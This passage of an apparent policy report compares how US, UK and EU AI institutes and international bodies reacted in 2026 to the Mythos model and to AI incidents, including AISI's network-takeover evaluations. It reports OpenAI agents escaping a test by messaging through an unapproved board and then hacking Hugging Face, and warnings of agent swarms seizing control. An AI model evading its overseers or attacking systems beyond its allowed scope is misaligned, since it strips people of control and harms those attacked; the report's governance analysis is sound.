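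The administration responded differently to reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control. In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. He also asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. The administration did not say how it would check whether the companies kept their promises, and it gave the institute no new task, though the institute employs some of the government's few experts on loss of control.

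### How much Mythos explains

The June order is the change most clearly due to Mythos. Mondaq says Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the administration to act after it had consistently resisted such measures. The order's contents also suggest Mythos's influence. It creates a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, which Davis Wright Tremaine compares to Project Glasswing, and gives selected partners early access to powerful models, as Anthropic had done. The publication halt followed from the order, if the reports about it are correct, and the export controls applied directly to Mythos 5.

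There were other causes for concern besides Mythos. The security company CrowdStrike had counted 89 per cent more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries than a year before, and Google had identified the first attackers to exploit an unpublished flaw with a technique that AI had developed. The administration might have written a similar order without Mythos, though probably later. Trump had rejected a draft in May that responded to the same danger, so the order's final terms also owed much to companies and officials who worried about delays to new products.

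The May agreements are a mixed case. They came within weeks of the announcement, but they extended a 2024 arrangement. The department also said it had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI action plan, both of which predated Mythos.

Other changes had more to do with politics. The new administration narrowed the institute's range of risks in 2025, and the latest name came from a dispute about what to call the technology. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic contributed to Burns's removal and may have affected how harshly officials treated the company's models in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had openly expressed contempt for the company. A comparable model from a developer on better terms with the White House might have led to the same order without the shutdown.

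Mythos affected the reporting line less directly. It made several powerful officials care about who tests AI models, and the confusion in June gave the White House a reason to bring the institute's leaders closer. The institute could do little to resist because it had no statute, few staff and a succession of short-lived directors. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who had shaped the administration's AI policy, were also leaving or had stepped back as the crisis unfolded. A body with stable leadership might have gained more of the new work after the same crisis.

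## The UK institute and the EU AI Office: the same shock under other rules

Mythos alarmed officials in London and Brussels in the same weeks as in Washington. Britain's AISI has no legal powers, yet it received the model early and published its findings in April 2026. The European Commission, whose AI Office enforces a binding law, was still negotiating access in July.

### The new name of February 2025

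British ministers had already changed the institute's mandate in 2025 for political reasons, as had happened in the United States. Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after an AI summit in Paris, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). He cited no accident or attack. In April, eWeek reported that Prime Minister Keir Starmer seemed to be moving toward a more business-friendly position, closer to American policy.

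Kyle explained the change ten days later in a statement to Parliament, which UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces. He said the staff worked on "serious AI risks with security implications" and named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. He also said the institute's work did not centre on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which his department dealt with elsewhere.

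Kyle said the staff had always had these priorities. That was true of weapons and cyberattacks, but not of everything on his list. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had mentioned biased advice from chatbots among the harms that justified the institute. When the government launched the institute that November, it promised tools for checking training data for bias (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Kyle therefore removed bias and gave ordinary crime much more weight.

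Supporters argued that security had always been central to the institute and that the new name described its work better, according to Improve the News' *UK*, a digest that presents competing readings of a story. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its policy database, describes "a broader mandate encompassing both safety and security risks" rather than a narrower one. That description fits the new work on crime but leaves out the loss of work on bias.

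People who wanted the government to cover wider social harms had more reason to object. As an example of his department's other work on bias, Kyle cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies but does not enforce anything. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that AI was doing "real damage" to rights such as equality and privacy, and that no single body coordinated AI regulation. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) credits the government with important steps on some risks, "especially around national security", but also finds that victims of some harms had no way to get redress.

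People worried about accidents and loss of control had a different concern, which was that "security" usually means protection against hostile people. All of Kyle's examples involved criminals or attackers, but a model could resist correction without anyone hostile behind it. Kyle did address this danger near the end of his statement, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as a warning that risks might also come "from the models themselves". He said the institute would be critical to dealing with those risks.

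### Did work on loss of control shrink?

AISI continued to work on loss of control after changing its name. In October 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that its research covered "risks from autonomous systems", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That December the institute reported that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving, as the House of Lords Library notes.

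Three of the seven research areas that the AI Security Institute listed in mid-2026 concern systems that do something other than what people want. Only two, cyber misuse and safeguards against misuse, mainly concern people with bad intentions. The institute was also distributing more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, but they cover several kinds of risk. In October its home page featured work on hacking by freely downloadable models, on how chatbots persuade people, and on a partnership with Google DeepMind. None of the three was mainly about loss of control, though a home page is a poor sample of the work of more than a hundred technical staff.

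The test drawn from FEMA's history was whether work on the older danger had fallen in absolute terms. We can't tell from lists of subjects, because a team stays on a list even if half its members move to another team. Kyle did not say whether the criminal misuse team would get new staff or take them from existing work, so some work may have been redirected toward crime. But ministers clearly did not end the work on loss of control, and in November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister about that danger.

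### Mythos in Britain

Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) early access to Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. AISI had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier systems on the same tasks. It published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

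The first set of tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second set used simulated networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish it, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

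The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed a second simulation, of industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial part. A newer version later became the first model to complete all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI had estimated in February that models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend.

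Other parts of government acted quickly. On 15 April the ministers Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that new models could do work that used to require rare expertise. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published his own letter in the *Financial Times* at the same time, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, cited AISI's evaluation when it urged operators of essential services to invest in their defences. The UK government announced that Jarvis, the security minister, had also asked leading AI companies to help build automated defences for the country's most important networks.

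AISI measured what the model could do and referred organisations to the NCSC for advice on protecting themselves. The two also published joint guidance for network defenders. Unlike the American institute's findings, AISI's were visibly used outside the institute. But the advice covered security updates, access controls and other ordinary precautions, and none of it required a new mandate.

Ministers' descriptions of AISI's job barely changed that spring. On 5 March, before the Mythos announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute existed to deepen understanding of the risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 28 April, three weeks after the announcement, he said its role was to build an evidence base, and that existing regulators should oversee the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament). When an MP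 asked in May whether voluntary commitments through AISI were still enough, the minister pointed to existing regulation and to new powers over chatbots (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*).

### Later changes, with other causes

The larger changes came after Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. He moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. He also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, chaired by Lord Vallance (Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026)). Ollie Ilott, a former director of AISI, became head of the Taskforce (Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026)). In September, Jade Leung became AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

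These appointments put people who know AISI well near the Prime Minister and brought the institute closer to the officials who promote AI in government. AISI had always had some support from the centre of government. It originated in a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

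A second shock also came in July, when several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unapproved message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after this (letter in House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

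In *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, Figueiredo (2026) reported that the government had refused that month to support a bill to ban superintelligent AI but said it was exploring narrower measures against national-security risks. Narayan (2026) wrote in a letter to another committee that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration.

On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out the first concrete proposals. Ministers would consider extending a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to cover the risk that autonomous systems evade human oversight, and would look at how organisations might report near misses. AISI and the NCSC began working out how the government should respond to a major incident involving AI agents, since such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies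 the government usually plans for. This task was new for AISI and dealt directly with loss of control.

Before the October budget, the government announced an extra £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million is almost twice AISI's yearly funding, though it may be spread over several years. The biosecurity money went to a separate laboratory, so it strengthened work on one catastrophic risk without adding to AISI's budget. In the budget as a whole, ministers gave another £500 million to testing advanced models, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, the Prime Minister's Office said.

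AISI still had no new powers. On 18 November a parliamentary committee identified ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any legal right of access to models. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from their own. Twelve days later Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. He also gave the institute the task of publishing details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting. The cybersecurity bill he promised to pass would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but this reporting duty would not give AISI access to unreleased models.

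Mythos clearly led to the evaluation and the warnings of April. The evidence that it caused the later changes is much weaker. A new prime minister changed the reporting line, and the work on agents followed an escape from a test. Mythos had added to the growing concern about cyberattacks that partly prompted the October funding, but the funding also responded to more recent security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

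### The EU AI Office: powers that started in August

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, European or not, to test those models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate a model itself. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these enforcement powers were due to start only in August 2026, four months after the announcement of Mythos.

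Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission asked Anthropic for information about the risks of Mythos under the Act, according to the technology blog Tech Jacks Solutions. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that once the enforcement powers began "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos.

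Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic in person for access to its Mythos model (Bloomberg, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). A few days later, Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA to Project Glasswing, which would have made it the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA advises on cybersecurity and does not enforce the AI Act. The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, as Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported.

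They had not finished when the American export controls of 12 June cut off foreign users. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). An advisory body to the French government called the episode the first real use of a "kill switch" over European access to American technology (*French AI and Digital Council's Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

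The AI Office's public record shows no change to its tasks or timetable as a result of Mythos. The start date of August 2026 had been in the Act since 2024, and the Commission used it as a threat rather than bringing it forward. The Commission could hardly have moved the date itself, because changing the Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. This fits Mahoney and Thelen's theory, in which strong veto players protect a detailed statute.

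The theory also points to a less obvious danger, drift. The Act applies to models that a developer places on the European market. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected partners, and lawyers could disagree about whether that counts as placing it on the market. If developers increasingly keep their most capable models for internal use or a few trusted customers, the Act will cover fewer of the most dangerous models even though no one has weakened it.

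More authority may not be enough either. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that the Act already reaches developers outside Europe, and that the AI Office mainly lacks the ability to test models' hacking skills itself rather than rely on developers' statements. It adds that the authorities cannot control copies of a model that anyone can download.

### Three bodies compared

| Part of the mandate | US institute, April–November 2026 | UK institute, April–November 2026 | EU AI Office, April–August 2026 |
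|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute | No statute | AI Act, unchanged |
| Tasks | Same list, with classified tests added | Same core, with planning for agent incidents and work on standards added | No reported change |
| Range of risks | Same list, but a separate federal process covers only hacking | Weapons, hacking, crime and loss of control | Large-scale risks from general-purpose models, as before |
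| Powers | None gained | None gained | Enforcement powers due in August under the 2024 timetable |
| Reporting line | Formally in NIST, informally to the White House | Moved to the Cabinet Office | Still part of the Commission |
| Freedom to publish | Halt on most reports | Published its Mythos results and its letter to the Prime Minister | No reported change |
| Budget and staff | About $15 million; two directors left | £66 million a year, and £120 million more announced | No reported increase because of Mythos |

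A strong legal basis seems to have protected the AI Office's mandate better than it secured access to Mythos. AISI received the model with no legal right to it, while the Commission had a law it could not yet enforce. The interruption of AISI's access in September showed that legal powers are still useful. But even an enforceable European right might have failed in June, since an American company could hardly obey an order from Brussels if an export control forbade it. The statute did prevent anyone from rewriting the Office's tasks in a few weeks, whether to improve or weaken them.

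Money helps explain how well an institute can use a shock. AISI had built its own attack simulations, could afford ten expensive runs of each, and had results from earlier models for comparison. The American institute had far less money but had still completed dozens of evaluations, so a lack of results cannot be the main reason officials gave it so little attention. Governments also give more money to bodies they already trust, so AISI's budget may partly be a result of its influence.

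The British and American institutes both moved closer to their heads of government. Burnham asked AISI to publish a warning about loss of control, while American officials reportedly told their institute to stop publishing. Being closer to a leader probably makes an institute's work depend more on that leader's preferences, which can change.

Leadership turnover looks less important in this comparison than in the American case alone. AISI had an interim director in mid-2026 and two new directors by November, yet it gained tasks and money. However, its chief technology officer stayed in senior posts throughout, and no minister removed a director after four days.

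Three cases are too few to separate these explanations. Compared with the American institute, AISI had more money and better relations with ministers, and its government was not in a dispute with Anthropic. Any of these, or the arrival of Burnham, could explain its better year. Unlike either institute, the AI Office has regulatory powers and belongs to an organisation of 27 countries, so its legal basis is only one possible reason for its stability.

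The three governments also experienced different shocks. The US Treasury worried about American banks, British ministers later had to deal with an attack on their own welfare department, and many Europeans learned in June how much they depended on the United States. Decisions in Washington also determined what the other two governments could test, so the three cases are not independent.

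## International AI bodies: what an incident could strengthen

If an AI system escaped its developer's control, copied itself to computers in several countries and began breaking into others, no international AI body could order the developer to do anything. Some could compare test results, explain the evidence or pass on a warning. In autumn 2026, governments discussed giving them more to do.

### The first week after an incident

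| Body | Members | Staff and money | Access to unreleased models | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | The members' own | Only what developers give each member | Shared methods and joint tests |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | UN support | None | The content of its reports |
| Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Secretariat run by ITU and UNESCO | None | Nothing binding |
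| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts | Secretariat run by Britain | None | The content of the report |
| OECD incident work | Mostly rich democracies | OECD staff | None | Definitions and reporting formats |
| US–China incident channel (planned) | Two governments | Not announced | Whatever each government has at home | Whether to send a warning |

The network is the only multilateral body covered here whose members test models themselves. When the members launched it in November 2024, their mission statement said they wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and "suggest solutions to address those risks" (Government of Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its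 coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the "re-focus" to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, not to any incident.

The new name leaves out "safety" (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). The stated purpose is also narrower, since measuring a risk is only part of reducing it. But all ten members stayed, including the United States (UKTN, *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*, 2025). The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay, because its own institute had dropped "safety" six months earlier.

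The network has since met in Seoul and issued a document on best practice, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes. Institutes that use the same methods could divide up the tests of an escaped model and check one another's findings within days. But they would need access to the model, and the White House's request to withhold models from AISI showed that one member's government can shut out another member. Britain's better-funded institute would also have to do much of the work.

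The UN panel's experts, who serve in a personal capacity, warned in June 2026 that AI might do catastrophic harm whether or not anyone misused it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Under General Assembly resolution 79/325, which created the panel, it is to publish one summary report a year, and its co-chairs may update the Assembly up to twice a year. After an incident, the panel could quickly brief diplomats on what scientists already knew, but it could not examine the model involved or question its developer.

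The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will next meet in New York in 2027, so an incident could easily occur many months before the next session. GDN Online reported that the first meeting was not intended to produce a treaty. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI, but its agenda is wide. In his opening speech, printed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, António Guterres called for common standards for the most advanced systems. He also spoke at length about children, computing power for poorer countries, and the energy and water that data centres use.

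Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a British summit in 2023. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel, so the report and the panel would probably give similar accounts of an incident. Short updates have come out between the report's main editions, which suggests it could summarise new evidence within weeks. Like the panel, it depends on what developers and institutes disclose.

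The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released a common framework for reporting AI incidents in early 2025. It also runs a public database, the AI Incidents Monitor, which ITU expects to support both mandatory and voluntary reporting. The database relies heavily on news reports, so it would be of little use for finding an incident that a developer had kept quiet. The OECD's definitions matter more. It counts an event as an "incident" only if harm results, and calls an event that could plausibly have led to harm a "hazard". A model's escape would be a hazard if the model was caught before it caused harm, so a duty to report only incidents would miss it.

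### What governments signed and what they announced

The main document that governments signed in autumn 2026 was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting President Macron hosted on 9 November. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text stayed open to others. The next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out one of the companies, Sakana AI. The wording also differs slightly between versions. The Canadian version calls for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification.

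The signatories committed to a common framework for testing the most advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and developers promised to keep a means of shutting models down, even during training and internal use. The passage on incidents is weaker, recognising the value of sharing information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a French safety group's complaint that the declaration lacked teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

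That same week in Paris, dozens of countries signed a declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Governments seem to agree publicly more easily on harms that voters already recognise than on weapons or loss of control.

The United States and China have announced more than they have put in writing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. On 20 September, Bessent said he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, but China's state news agency said only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The negotiators did not discuss American export controls on chips, according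 to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the White House said the two countries had agreed to set up the channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). But the presidents had not reached a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two governments planned to establish (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

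Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Voice of America reported that month that Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement included this. Xi and President Biden made a similar agreement in 2024, that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation on AI followed before the 2026 talks, according to The Standard.

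Activity at the UN also consisted mostly of speeches. France convened a Security Council meeting on 23 September, at which Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forcing countries to take sides in technology. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when his country leads the G20 in 2027 (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)).

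On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He named safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight as possible starting points (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should use the panel and the Dialogue to build cooperation (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He can propose a framework, but only governments can give either body new duties.

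### Did a shock cause any of this?

The UN bodies and the network's new name came before Mythos, and no AI incident seems to have prompted them. About a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to hold talks. The model may have made the American side more willing to talk, since Bessent had been one of the officials most alarmed by it. But The Standard reported that analysts before the summit pointed to wider shared fears about autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons.

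The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test, happened in July, so it cannot have led to the talks. Officials had already planned a September meeting when Reuters reported on it on 21 July (Washington Examiner, 2026, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The attack more plausibly influenced what the governments discussed when they met. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited it on 12 September when he called on the industry to slow down, and warned that a more capable group of agents might take control of computers across the internet (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). Bessent proposed the incident channel on 20 September, and Amodei addressed the Security Council on 23 September.

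Guterres's speeches also fit this explanation. At the start of July he was already asking for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods of verifying risks. He used nearly the same words in November, but by then he had added incidents, near misses and a deadline. The Paris Call similarly refers to "AI control incidents". The Hugging Face attack may therefore have put incident reporting on the agenda of meetings that would have happened anyway, much as Kingdon's theory would predict. No participant seems to have said publicly that the attack was the reason. Mythos, the autumn's cyberattacks and the companies' own warnings also added to the pressure for incident reporting.

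### An IAEA for AI

At the September meeting the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom and said the world must now regulate it too. The best-known proposal for an agency modelled on the IAEA came from a developer, OpenAI. *Governance of superintelligence*, published by Altman and two colleagues in May 2023, argued that projects above some level of capability or computing power would eventually need an international authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies released them.

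Guterres said the following month that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create it. His advisory body on AI did not recommend one in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), but suggested that states might need an institution with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different design, in which an international organisation would certify countries rather than inspect companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether its rules and enforcement met a minimum standard. Members would not buy AI products from uncertified countries or sell them specialised chips. Countries oversee aviation in a similar way, and the design would keep foreign inspectors out of companies'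 laboratories. But it would work only if the main chip-producing and AI-buying countries joined, and it would not cover military systems.

Inspection is the hardest part of the nuclear model to copy. AI models cannot be counted like uranium, and Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. They also think the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements when it could regulate at home. A frightening enough incident might give the United States that incentive, but inspectors who could copy a model's weights would still be a security risk for both countries.

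The IAEA was also part of a bargain in which countries that accepted inspections expected help with nuclear power and medicine. Poorer countries want something similar from AI governance. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of chips, and Guterres wants a global fund for skills, data and computing power. An agency that offered only inspections would attract few of these countries, but one that also spread advanced AI might make more people able to misuse it, a problem the IAEA has had with nuclear technology since it opened.

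Speed is another objection. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953 and it opened in 1957, which was quick for a treaty organisation but would be very slow for AI. Amodei's more modest suggestions to the Security Council were narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify what models can do. The ban would be the easiest to agree on, partly because it would add little to the convention against biological weapons, which has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectors. Verification would be worth more and would meet most of the objections to an IAEA for AI.

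### Who would gain and who would be left out

The network could probably take on new duties fastest, because ministers can instruct their institutes without a treaty. It already has a British coordinator, and AISI has begun planning for incidents involving AI agents. The Paris Call mentions the network as a way to make test results comparable, and Wilkinson and colleagues want institutes to have formal mandates for responding to crises. A joint technical account of an incident would be a natural first task. However, only four of the network's ten members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) were on the list of Paris signatories by 10 November. The American institute could not easily take part if the White House still controlled what it published.

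The OECD could extend a reporting format to near misses within months, since this would mostly require agreement on definitions. States that adopted the format would still have to decide whether to make reporting compulsory. The UN panel could write a special report, but any decision in the Dialogue would have to satisfy governments that disagree widely. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that consensus at the UN tends to produce the weakest terms that all members will accept, and that spending cuts are worsening the UN's lack of technical capacity.

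In the first hours of an incident, the most powerful governments would probably talk to each other and to the developer and ignore the rest of these bodies. A prompt warning between the United States and China could stop more damage than a declaration with many signatures, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. It might also keep either country from mistaking the other's runaway system for a deliberate attack. The planned channel covers incidents that threaten national security, so an incident that strengthened it would favour work on catastrophic risk. An incident that strengthened the Dialogue might have a more mixed effect because it covers so many other subjects.

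The Security Council could do far more if both the United States and China felt threatened. It is the only international body that could impose duties on every state, as it did within three weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the five permanent members had a common enemy. If the United States blamed a Chinese model for an incident, or China blamed an American one, either country could veto any resolution.

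Most countries would be left out of talks between the US and China. The 1986 nuclear notification convention requires countries to warn others at risk, but nothing announced about the US–China channel would require either country to warn Brazil, India or even the EU. Kenya is the only African member of the network, and China belongs to neither the network nor the OECD. China has AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). After a serious incident, those countries might hear one explanation from China while America's allies heard another from the US. The UN panel is less well equipped than the institutes, but it would then have an advantage over them because its experts come from every region and answer to no government. To use that advantage, the panel would need evidence from developers, who have no obligation to provide it.

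## Which AI incidents would push an institute which way

An incident would bring these bodies new work only if officials thought the work belonged to them, which depends largely on the kind of incident. If criminals used a model to steal a hospital's records, the police and the cybersecurity agency would take charge. But if the model stole the same records on its own during a test, officials might disagree about which agency should respond.

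The table answers four questions about each of five kinds of incident. The answers are forecasts based mainly on the theories of Birkland and Kingdon. Some of them could first be checked in the second half of 2026.

| Incident | Who would get the blame | Who would claim the problem | Proposal closest to ready | Work on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI-aided cyberattack | The attackers, and whoever ran the weak systems | Cybersecurity and intelligence agencies, police | Faster security updates, reporting of attacks, tests of hacking skills | Loses, unless new money covers the new duties |
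| Attempted biological attack | The attackers, then the developer | Police, health and defence agencies | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, stricter tests before release | Little change or a small loss |
| AI system outside its operators' control | The developer | Unsettled | Incident reporting, compulsory means of shutdown | Gains, if officials agree that control was the problem |
| Market or infrastructure failure | The bank or operator that relied on AI | Financial and infrastructure regulators | Trading halts, backup systems | Little change |
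| Widespread harm to consumers or children | The company that sold the product | Consumer and media regulators | Age checks, limits on chatbots | Loses if ministers give the institute part of the job |

More agencies would claim a role after a large cyberattack than after any other kind of incident. In the United States, the order of June 2026 already put the NSA, CISA and the Treasury in charge of testing models for hacking skills. The order also makes AI-enabled intrusions a priority for federal prosecutors under existing laws on computer crime and fraud, according to a summary by the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An institute would probably help these agencies measure what a model had contributed to the attack, but the agencies would set the institute's priorities.

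An attempted biological attack involving an AI model would raise the standing of work on catastrophic risk, though an institute might not get much of that work. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, Congress tightened the rules for laboratories that held dangerous microbes, and most of the new money for vaccines and drugs went through health agencies. In October 2026 the British government likewise put its new biosecurity money into a separate laboratory. But someone would have to establish how much the model had helped the attackers, and an institute would have a strong claim to that task because few other public bodies have tested models for this kind of help.

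Experienced regulators already handle market failures. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent, partly because of automated trading, and mostly recovered within the hour. Five weeks later, the securities regulator approved pauses in the trading of individual shares, which required no new body. After a similar event, an AI institute would probably advise the regulator.

If AI harmed children, politicians would also have a proposal ready. The White House lists protecting children among the aims of the legislative framework that President Trump presented in March 2026, and British ministers have new powers over chatbots. An institute would have to move staff from other work only if ministers wanted it to test consumer products. This is more likely at AISI than at the American institute, because AISI's criminal misuse team already works with the Home Office.

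The five kinds of incident can overlap. Wilkinson and colleagues expect AI crises to spread from one field to another, as when a cyberattack causes a market panic. Officials would then have to decide what kind of incident it was, and their decision would affect which body got the work.

### The Hugging Face breach

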